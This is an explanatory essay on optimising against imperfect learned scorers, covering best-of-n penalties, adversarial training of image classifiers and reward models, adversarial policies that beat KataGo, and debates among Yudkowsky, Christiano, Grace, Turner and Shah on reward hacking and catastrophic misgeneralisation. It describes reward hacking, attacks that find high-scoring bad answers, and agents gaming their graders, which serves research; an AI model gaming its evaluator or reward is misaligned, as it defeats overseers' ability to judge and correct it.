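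The earlier extrapolation example shows the difficulty. Its scorer was M(x) = x, the true value was x − x²/20, the data covered x from 0 to 1, and the search could go up to 30. We can limit the search by subtracting w · (x − 1)² from the score of any x above 1.

| Penalty weight w | Design chosen | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | −15 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 4.95 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| No search beyond the data | 1 | 0.95 |

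A weight of 0.05 is nearly ideal, since the best possible true value is 5. But an engineer can't learn this from the records, which look almost the same whether the true value keeps rising after 1 or soon collapses. A cautious engineer will choose a high weight and miss most of the possible improvement.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply the same principle to best-of-n. They train a small network on a language model's typical answers, where it learns to predict the internal signals that each answer produces in the reward model. Its prediction error tends to be larger for unusual answers. They then pick the answer with the highest

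r(x) − λ · (prediction error).

This rule avoids the prediction errors that curious agents seek out. It adds about as much computation as running the reward model does.

They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of reasoning problems: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (other kinds of reasoning). The small network was trained only on answers to problems like those in GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

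| How the program chose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Lowest prediction error | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both combined | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BIG-Bench Hard, though much less on MATH-500. But on the two less familiar sets, the program did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the reward model. The results on those sets are therefore better evidence that typical answers are often right than that a penalty can make up for a poor scorer.

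Accuracy also depended on what the small network had to predict. On GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was 81.0 per cent when the network predicted the reward model's signals, but never above 74.9 per cent when it predicted the output of a random network, the usual technique for curious agents.

An earlier method by Huang's team keeps the overall distribution of chosen answers close to the original one. Yu and colleagues acknowledge its strong guarantees but consider it too conservative, because it penalises all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their own rule can also penalise good answers, since a correct but original solution may produce a large prediction error. It gives little or no penalty to a common misconception, because that is a typical answer.

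Picking from 512 answers is also a fairly weak search. The small network is a learned model with its own errors, so a generator trained long enough against the combined score might find strange answers that the network happens to predict well.

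## Making the scorer harder to fool

Restraining the search leaves the scorer's errors in place. Developers can also look for those errors and train the scorer on them. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with fooling images in 2014, but their search still found images that fooled the fifteenth network they trained. A more systematic method starts from real photographs, which come with correct labels.

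### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the aim in one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x is a training picture and y is its label. L is the training loss (high when the network is wrong), and S is the set of permitted changes δ. The inner maximum is an attack that looks for the permitted change that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked pictures.

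For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, each colour value could change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Training repeated this loop:

1. Take a batch of pictures with their labels, and add a random permitted change to each picture.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each colour value, and move every value two steps in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back any value that is now more than eight steps from the original.
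4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.

Each update needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one. The attack on the next batch targets the updated network, so the attacks adapt as the network changes.

The method works only if the attack comes close to the worst permitted change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues attacked each of several pictures from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concede that a much worse change could exist that gradient-based attacks don't find. When they trained a network against a weaker attack, which took a single large step instead of several small ones, it learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to the stronger one.

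Their digit classifier got 98.8 per cent of ordinary digits right and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 87.3 and 45.8 per cent. The same design with ordinary training got 95.2 per cent of ordinary photographs right. Small networks sometimes gave every picture the same label.

A made-up example shows why making a classifier harder to fool can lower its accuracy. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. The shape of the ears gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. There is also a faint pattern in 10,000 pixel values, which average 0.005 above mid-grey for cats and 0.005 below it for dogs, each with a random variation of 0.1. The average of these values varies by only 0.1/√10,000, or 0.001, so it gives the wrong answer about three times in ten million. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will therefore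 rely on the pattern. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.01 can move a cat's average from 0.005 to −0.005, which makes nearly every answer wrong. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the ears instead, so its accuracy on unaltered images falls to 95 per cent.

Ilyas and colleagues call this kind of pattern a non-robust feature. If the scorer doesn't use the pattern, a search for a higher "cat" score has to change the ears, and a person can see that change.

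#### The permitted changes

The method assumes that the original label stays correct after every permitted change. Mądry and colleagues point out that if each pixel can change by more than half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture uniform grey. No classifier could then give the right answer, so the permitted changes have to be small.

Good results therefore apply only to images close to real photographs. A network that resists every change of eight steps could still give a high score to static, which is much further from any photograph. Text raises another difficulty, because a small change to the text may require a large change to its score. For example, adding "not" can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

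### Maximising a robust classifier's score

Even so, adversarial training changes what a longer search finds. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used gradients to maximise the score of an adversarially trained classifier, without an image generator or the blurring and layering described earlier. They got recognisable pictures in many ImageNet categories, although the classifier was only 45 per cent accurate. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a robust classifier produced meaningful features of the chosen category, while an ordinary one produced imperceptible, meaningless changes.

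The search started from a blurry random picture that already had the typical colours and layout of the chosen category, and it had to stay within a fixed distance of that picture. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the score rises towards recognisable objects from such starting points, but it doesn't show what the highest-scoring possible picture looks like.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured the quality of their pictures with two automatic scores. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many categories. Their pictures scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. Their pictures scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers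 suggest that the Inception Score overstated the quality of their pictures because the pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. On this explanation, the search against one classifier had partly exploited the Inception Score, which is itself a proxy for quality.

Robust classifiers can also learn a feature that people can see but isn't the one they wanted. When Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, maximising its score sometimes changed the background instead of the animal.

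### Changes that also affect people

If a robust classifier relies on features that people see, changes that fool it may also affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this with 119 online participants. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then had to choose one of nine kinds of animal.

They measured the size of a change by the distance

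‖δ‖ = √( Σ δ_i² ),

where the sum runs over all 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. The greatest possible distance between two pictures is about 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of up to 30 have little effect on what people see. Spread evenly, a change of 30 moves each value by about 20 of its 255 steps, so it is small compared with the difference between two photographs but by no means invisible.

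Changes of that size, made to fool a robust classifier, led people to give answers that didn't match the original animal about 90 per cent of the time. When the search aimed for a particular animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Changes made to fool an ordinary classifier barely affected people's answers, and neither did blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal within the same limit. Varying how long people saw the pictures, from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

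The robust classifier was still easier to mislead than people were. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to have the same effect on people. Since the classifier is an imperfect model of human vision, smaller changes that mislead people might be found with a better model.

A search can therefore change a human judge's answers too, and testing the judge with random changes would not reveal this. A reward model trained on human judgements is a rough model of the judges, and could guide such a search. This is a reason to doubt that human approval is a perfectly safe target.

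These results are weaker evidence that people would give their highest scores to noise. The altered pictures had visible features of another animal, so it is debatable whether the participants were wrong. In one test, the search started from random noise, and participants chose the intended animal about 70 per cent of the time. But many of those pictures were unconvincing, and participants, like an ordinary classifier, could not answer "none of these".

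### Image robustness in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of the leaderboard's robust classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three of the four tests.

| Photographs | Permitted change, in steps of 255 | Robust classifiers, ordinary photographs (average) | Robust classifiers, under attack (average) | Best ordinary classifier, ordinary photographs |
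|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 91.0 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories instead of ten. The best ordinary classifiers use better designs, which explains part of the gap in ordinary accuracy. Where Bunzel could compare a robust classifier with an ordinary one of exactly the same design, the robust one was 8 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14 on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet.

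The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison got 93.6 per cent of ordinary photographs right and 75.3 per cent under attack. The second figure is a large improvement on the 45.8 per cent of 2017, although the attacks were different. Changes of at most eight steps still made it misclassify about 18 in every 100 test pictures, or roughly a fifth of those it had classified correctly before the attack.

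More training data and larger networks make a scorer harder to fool, but only slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2 per cent on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4 per cent. At those rates, increasing the data about 18,000 times, from the smallest dataset to the largest, would help about as much as making the model ten times larger. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more.

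*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that, as existing methods are scaled up, their accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90 per cent. Matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 fast chips of the time.

People also scored only about 90 per cent on the attacked pictures. According to the same study, about one attacked picture in ten no longer fitted its label, so even changes of this size broke the test's assumption that the label stays correct. A classifier that scores 75 per cent may therefore be about 15 points below the best possible score, not 25.

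### Adversarially trained reward models

For reward models, developers need another way to find bad answers that score highly, because there is no obvious set of harmless changes to a text. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model for this. They trained a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second one scores very badly. The attacker's reward for an answer was

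- R₁ − λ · R₂, if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt;
- R₁ minus a large constant, otherwise.

R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ was between 8 and 12. If λ is 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −3 with the second model gets a reward of 31, while one that scores 1 with both gets −9. The attacker learns to look for strong disagreement between the two scores, not just high scores.

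Human judges compared the resulting answers with others that the target had scored lower. For three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, the judges found the attacker's answer worse in 100, 83 and 79 per cent of cases respectively. The first model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Most of these answers would look odd to a reader, but they were much closer to normal text than the programming terms that outscored GPT-5.

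To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each bad answer with an ordinary one and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

They tested the repair on reward models with 8 billion parameters. A language model trained against the repaired version kept its improvement for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in, but its best performance was only slightly better. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the bad answers were too similar.

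An ordinary test would barely have shown the difference. The score on RewardBench, which measures how well reward models judge prepared pairs of answers, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. The attack failed after two rounds, but this is limited evidence of safety because another kind of search might still find exploits.

#### Errors that an ensemble shares

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. Bukharin and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles slowed reward hacking without preventing it.

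A short calculation shows why. Let the error of member i be s + e_i, where s is common to all members and e_i is its own independent error. The average of k members has an error variance of

Var(s) + Var(e) / k.

If the shared error s and each member's independent error both have a variance of 0.5, a single member's score has an error variance of 1. Averaging five members reduces it to 0.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505, but adding members can never bring it below 0.5. Disagreement between members doesn't reveal the shared error, because s raises or lowers every score by the same amount. A search that maximises the average minus a penalty for disagreement will therefore tend to find answers with a high s.

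Members of an ensemble often share errors because they start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons. The fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved against three networks at once relied on shared errors. Bukharin's team acknowledge that the attack on reward models can't find such errors, where both models score a bad answer highly.

Disagreement is still informative in extreme cases. Its correlation with quality, as measured by a gold scorer, was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the attacker's answers. A penalty for disagreement therefore adds mostly noise while answers are ordinary, but becomes useful once the search has found something strange.

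#### Fresh labels from people

People can catch errors that all the reward models share, provided they can see what is wrong. Developers can ask people to judge the answers that the optimiser currently produces, then add those judgements to the training data. In Atari games, this prevented the persistent reward hacking that Ibarz and colleagues saw when they froze the reward model.

Fresh human labels would also correct a weakness of automatic labelling. With the 340-billion-parameter reward model, people did not find the attacker's answer worse in 21 per cent of cases. Automatically labelling all the attacker's answers as worse would therefore have trained the reward model on some wrong labels. But human labels are expensive, and Bukharin and colleagues had people judge only 50 answers per method.

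People also have to keep checking throughout training, because new exploits can appear late. Even then, they will reward a fake that convinces them, as they did when the robot hand was in front of the object.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

Go is a favourable test of the hope that these errors will disappear once a system becomes good enough at its task. The best programs play far better than any person, the rules limit what an opponent can do, and resisting a clever opponent is part of playing well. Unlike in the cats and dogs example, average skill and robustness don't inherently conflict.

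KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and a search to examine possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to exploit it. The opponent played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could get the network's evaluation of any position, but had no access to the network's weights. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

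The opponent used only positions reached through legal moves and did not need strange-looking inputs. People could learn both to defend against the attack and to carry it out themselves. KataGo was very strong on average, but it still badly misjudged some positions that could be reached in play.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023 the new network beat the original opponent in 94.1 per cent of games even without search, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But new opponents soon overcame the defence.

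Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained opponents won. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues consider its standard networks superhuman at 64 visits or more.

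| Network attacked | Opponent | Visits | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained original | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Same as above | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last opponent in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
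| After nine rounds | Same as above | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained original | 65,536 | 78% |

The figure of 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

More search often helped the network under attack. The separately trained opponent won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Other opponents kept winning at much higher settings, so more search did not solve the problem. The separately trained opponent also needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the network it attacked.

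The nine-round defence had looked successful against familiar opponents. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 per cent of games against the opponent it had trained on, and later versions also beat the earlier opponents. Most new attacks were variations on the original one. People found the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo's training against one did not carry over well to the next.

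Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from how these programs learn. They play almost entirely against copies of themselves, which share their misjudgements and have little incentive to explore positions that would expose those errors.

In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest ways to produce many different attacks with less computing power. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while opponents search for its weaknesses, so that an attacker no longer has a fixed target.

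## Would a powerful agent make the world unrecognisable?

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this recogniser into much more intelligent machines as their basic emotion, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them. The recogniser would be a learned scorer, and each intelligent machine would be an agent that tries to raise the score the recogniser gives.

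In *Magical Categories* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, revisits his dispute with Hibbard over this plan. Yudkowsky had predicted that such a machine would cover the galaxy with smiley faces the size of molecules. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people, could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person. People can easily tell a molecular smiley face from a happy human, he argued, so the machine could too.

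### Smiles and smiley faces

Yudkowsky grants that a human smile and a molecular smiley face are different pictures and easy to tell apart, but deciding which counts as a smile is hard. Suppose the training pictures show smiles on one side and frowns, cats, boats and cars on the other. Years later the machine encounters galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smiley faces. A rule that groups the molecular faces with the smiles fits every training picture, but so does a rule that groups them with the cats and boats.

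Even for tiny pictures, labelling most of the examples leaves many possible definitions of a smile. There are 512 possible black-and-white pictures of 3 by 3 pixels, and 2^512 ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. After someone has labelled 500 of the pictures, 4,096 of these divisions still fit every label. Yudkowsky's own example uses pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 of these, so any training set leaves almost all of them unlabelled.

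We can't tell from the count which rule a learner will pick. A network that chose at random among the rules that fit would do no better than guessing on new photographs, and real networks do far better. So the outcome depends on how the learner generalises, and the labels alone can't guarantee that it generalises as people want.

People find the answer obvious because they know what the label is for. Someone sorting paintings would label the Mona Lisa as smiling, even though she is only paint. Hibbard excludes the molecular face because he does not want a machine to make such things. Photographs of smiles do not contain that information.

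Yudkowsky argued that the plan would fail even with a perfect recogniser. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it had the means, it could take a face, wire it into a permanent smile and make copies. The score would still be high because it ignores everything about people except their smiles, which makes this an extreme case of the neglected variables described earlier. In 2004 Hibbard changed the proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would help to define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce whatever it classed as a programmer saying yes.

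A machine able to remake the galaxy would presumably understand what Hibbard had meant. But the recogniser fixes the machine's goal early on, and understanding the designer's intention later gives the machine no reason to adopt it. Defenders of Yudkowsky's position often say that such a machine would know what people want and not care. The 2008 essay focuses instead on the difficulty of conveying a category like "good" through examples at all. Better learning would weaken the essay's claim, but not the claim that the machine wouldn't care.

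### The argument in five premises

The smiley faces are one instance of a general argument, which has five premises.

1. The agent searches widely for whatever its evaluation rates highest.
2. The evaluation contains errors.
3. Some of these errors outscore every good outcome.
4. The agent can bring the outcomes in question about.
5. Nothing in the agent rejects them.

Write the rating of a plan p as

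E(p) = V(p) + e(p),

where V is the plan's true value and e is the error. A bad plan b then outranks a good plan g if

e(b) − e(g) > V(g) − V(b).

If the best good plan has a true value of 100 and an error of 5, a disastrous plan with a true value of −1,000 needs an error above 1,105 to score higher. Many small errors in an evaluation are therefore weak evidence that a disastrous plan would rank first. That would require a very large error on a plan whose true value is very low.

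The conclusion also needs all five premises to be true. Someone who thinks each is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at about 33 per cent. The total risk of a bad outcome could be higher, since an agent could also go wrong in ways that don't involve a mistaken evaluation.

Even if all five hold, they establish only that the agent would choose something bad, not that a person would find the result unrecognisable. A galaxy of molecular smiley faces would be an orderly but alien pattern, while a person would recognise a warehouse of living faces wired into smiles and be horrified. The world would look like static only if the evaluation favoured static in particular, as the reward for large image files did.

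### Errors in the learned evaluation

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that may not be true and whose source he never managed to trace. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees without tanks. They trained a network on half the photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers' test could not reveal this, because the weather differed in the same way in both halves.

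Ten years after that essay, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, one of the originators of training from human comparisons, disagreed about whether such errors can be removed. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay that Zack Davis published in 2024, quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever function it learned. By this he meant special inputs from outside the training data that look typical by the standards of that data, yet on which the function departs from what people intended. He did not expect anyone to have a competitive way of training networks without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, at least not before people were trying to build human-level AI from them. More computing power alone, in any realistic amount, would not be enough. (He added that he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow a billion dollars to work on the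 problem if Goodfellow thought he could use it.)

Christiano was more hopeful. He guessed that classifying every slightly altered photograph correctly takes a larger network, and hence more data, than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Image results since then tend to support Christiano on the question he addressed, since robust classifiers have improved and larger networks are harder to fool. But the attacks in those tests changed real photographs by only a few brightness steps, while Yudkowsky was talking about anything a powerful intelligence could find. The Go experiments come closer to testing his claim, because the attacker could use any position that legal moves can reach. Newly trained opponents still won a large share of games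 against each repaired network. Christiano may therefore be right about small changes to photographs, and Yudkowsky about wider searches.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes a different part of the worry. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) Earlier writers had feared that a machine's picture of human values would leave out one vital thing. For example, an agent that valued experience but lacked anything like boredom might fill the universe with repetitions of the single best experience. Grace points out that one could say the same of faces, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that learn from photographs don't leave out noses, though a programmer describing a face by hand might well leave one out.

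Davis adds that English speakers say "a lovely little old house" rather than "an old little lovely house", though few could state the rule. Language models follow it without being programmed to. This is good evidence that learning from examples captures details that people would leave out of a list. It also counts against a comparison in *Magical Categories*, which likened Hibbard's plan to training a network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and hoping that it would produce winning ones. In 2016 a network from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo chose its moves without search and won 85 per cent of its games against a program that played like a good amateur.

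Davis accepts Grace's point about omissions but, unlike some readers, isn't reassured by it. Even if a function that an agent uses to check whether an action looks good is right on virtually every natural case, it isn't safe to use in an enormous search for unnatural ones, where it may behave very differently.

### When an error beats every good outcome

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made a similar objection to the faces. He said he would take notice once the image that a system rates as most face-like looked human. In the discussion that followed, one commenter pointed out that a face generator has something like a most typical output, produced by setting all its random inputs to zero, and that this output is an ordinary face. Another replied that this is the wrong test, because a generator only has to produce typical cases, while an agent that wants good outcomes needs a way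 of judging outcomes that stays reliable at the highest scores.

The reply is right about what a maximising agent would need. But Santurkar and colleagues used a robust classifier to produce recognisable objects, which partly answers Soares. Their search, though, stayed too close to its starting pictures to find the most face-like image.

Much also depends on how an agent adds up its ratings. Suppose the score is the total number of smiles. A smiley face made of 5,000 carbon atoms weighs about 10^−22 kilograms, so the matter in one 70-kilogram person would make about 7 × 10^23 of them. Even if the recogniser gave each tiny face only a billionth of the credit for a real smile, together they would outscore the person by a factor of 7 × 10^14. A very slight error is enough to dominate the total if the agent can repeat it without limit. If the score is instead the share of living people who are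 smiling, the tiny faces add nothing unless the recogniser also classifies them as people.

Davis is cautiously optimistic that developers can remove such errors, though he describes himself as no expert. He cites an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits. Its accuracy held up until the attacker could make fairly large changes, and those changes made sense to a person, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 7 or a 4. The result of Gaziv and colleagues, whose altered animals misled people as well as networks, is similar evidence. Davis concludes that better methods, perhaps with much more computing, may remove most adversarial examples, and that these examples needn't be a reason to give up on building AI from neural networks. He also notes that some meaningless specks remained in the altered digits and that other kinds of attack still worked.

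A commenter on his essay doubted that adversarial training could protect an evaluation of the whole world. Developers using this method must specify what the attacker may do and supply the right answer for each attacked case. An agent trying to optimise the universe could change anything, and two states of the world that are close by some numerical measure can differ greatly in value. Developers could ask people to judge each new case, but this would be slow because networks need so many labels. People might also misjudge some cases, since they seem to have adversarial examples too.

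This is a strong objection to copying the method from photographs. It is weaker when an agent's actions are limited, because developers can describe the attack. A warehouse robot has far fewer ways to exploit its evaluation than an agent that can build anything physics allows.

Another commenter wondered whether some categories are too irregular for any robust classifier. A tiny change to a business plan can alter what a company does and determine whether it survives, so the line between profitable and unprofitable plans may be jagged at every scale. Davis answered that a true relationship between plans and profits still exists, and that the problem is the tools for learning it. In any case, a jagged boundary mostly leads to confusion between similar plans. An agent might mistake a failing bakery for a successful one, but it would still be choosing a recognisable business.

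### How widely the agent searches

Grace sets out the usual reasons for expecting superhuman systems to pursue goals before she disputes the case built on them. Goal-directed behaviour is likely to be useful, for instance commercially. Training may produce it even if nobody intends it. Some theoretical arguments also suggest that a system with weak goals will come to pursue them more strongly over time.

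None of these reasons implies that the agent looks for the highest-rated plan among all possible plans. A family that wants a good holiday has a goal, but it compares a handful of destinations and books one. Some participants in the debate over Grace's faces suggested that future agents might plan the way image generators draw, by sampling from familiar kinds of plans and favouring those with good results. Such an agent would be unlikely to come up with molecular smiley faces.

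The critics replied that this kind of planner gets its safety by staying close to what is typical. One predicted that if an image generator were trained on every sort of picture except faces and then steered by a face classifier, any faces it produced would be bad and nightmarish. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this. If people want an agent to do something new, such as cure a disease by an unknown route, the records of past plans will contain few examples to sample from, and the developers will be tempted to give the score more weight.

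The same critic observed that most good futures would also look weird to us, just as a container port would have puzzled someone from 1400. Strangeness is therefore a poor test of whether an agent has gone wrong, and a rule that kept the world recognisable would also block some large improvements.

A very wide search also makes a transformed world less likely, because it finds errors in the agent's predictions as well as in its evaluation. A plan that gets a high rating because of a mistaken prediction will usually fail when the agent tries it, as the tricks learned in the imagined Doom room failed in the real game. The plan may still do damage, but it won't produce the outcome the agent predicted. An agent can remake the world according to a faulty evaluation only if its predictions are much more reliable than that evaluation.

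### What the agent can bring about

Molecular smiley faces require technology that can arrange matter atom by atom on an enormous scale, which Yudkowsky assumes a superintelligence would acquire. This assumption also explains why he expects no warning, since a machine without such technology has to please people to get its smiles.

The experiments with games support a modest version of this. In NetHack, for example, the agent had to become good at surviving before it could fool the check for the Oracle. But controlling a character in a game is very different from controlling the matter of a galaxy, and no experiment has tested anything in between.

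The agents in those experiments also raised their scores in ways a person can understand once someone explains them, such as steering a boat in circles. Their environments all allowed only a limited range of actions, so we can infer little from their behaviour about what would score highest for an agent with far more options.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. Extinction does not require an unrecognisable world, since an empty city with its streets and shops intact would be easy to recognise. Evidence that optimised results tend to stay intelligible therefore should not greatly reassure someone who fears extinction.

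### Turner's case against grader optimisation

The premise that nothing in the agent rejects a fooling plan has drawn the most detailed criticism. In two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that the premise holds only for agents with one particular design, which he calls grader optimisation. One part of such an agent proposes plans and another part, the grader, rates them. The agent aims only to find the plans that the grader rates highest.

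Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. The first cares about doing those things, while the second cares only about plans that his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, and he picks plans by consulting a mental model of her. At first the two act alike. As the second child gets smarter, he notices that his mother likes the gym teacher and gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve being near the gym. Much later, he discovers that if he writes a certain string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at the right angle, his model of her returns a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

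The symbols on the blackboard are the closest example in this debate to a fooling image. They would look like nonsense to anyone who walked in, but the rest of the classroom would be unchanged. A plan can look like noise without making the world look like noise, because its high rating comes from how the grader responds to the plan, not from what the plan achieves.

The child who values hard work has no such interest in his mother's ratings. He also rates plans before he acts, but he is not looking for the plan with the highest possible rating. Similarly, an agent that values diamonds wants diamonds to exist. If it foresaw that a plan would merely trick it into expecting diamonds, it would count that against the plan.

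Turner thinks making the grader cleverer is a losing strategy. He gave a probability of about 95 per cent that developers will fail to train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent agent, and about 90 per cent even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He expects the same failure when the agent's goal is as simple as planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses. He also considered capping the grader's ratings at 1, so that some good plans reach the maximum, but expected many bad plans to reach it too. If a thousand good plans and a million bad ones tied at the maximum, an agent choosing among them at random would pick a good one about once in a thousand times.

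His criticism applies to agents that seek high scores for their own sake, and an agent that developers reward during training need not become one. He is also not describing an agent that tampers with the machinery that rates it, since the grader could be imaginary, such as Albert Einstein judging the plan after long reflection.

One critic objected that the diligent child can also fall for a bad plan. The child might read a popular book about the brain, decide that surgery would cure his distraction, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the difference is that the child doesn't go looking for such mistakes. If such plans are rare, a child who considers only a handful of plans will probably never come across one.

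### The replies of Shah and Byrnes

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah answered that the few plans an agent considers are selected, not random, so it matters what they were selected for. A plan generator that learned from a faulty score might put a fooling plan among its first five suggestions.

Shah mainly objects that Turner's alternative has a similar problem. Nearly every proposal for safe AI relies on people to supply information about what is good, and that information can fail to shape the agent as intended. A grader optimiser may trick its grader, and an agent with its own values may have acquired the wrong ones. The mother might intend to raise a child who values hard work but end up with one who values difficult challenges and takes harder and harder courses while his marks get worse.

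The same can happen with diamonds. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent, the agent may come to value pictures. If the training rewards thoughts about pretty, transparent stones, the agent may later fill the universe with clear quartz. A universe of quartz would be as alien as one of molecular smiley faces, yet the agent's evaluations would be correct by its own standards, because it wants quartz. This is goal misgeneralisation, as described in the first section, and it leads to an unrecognisable world without the premise that Turner attacks.

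Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. One person may be fanatical about pink diamonds and another about white ones, but both would make diamonds if they had the power. Removing one of the many influences that make an agent seek diamonds would not normally turn it against them. Shah agreed that a missing influence does little harm. He was concerned about a value with the wrong content, which the agent would pursue just as hard as the right one. He added that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the agent can't exploit its errors.

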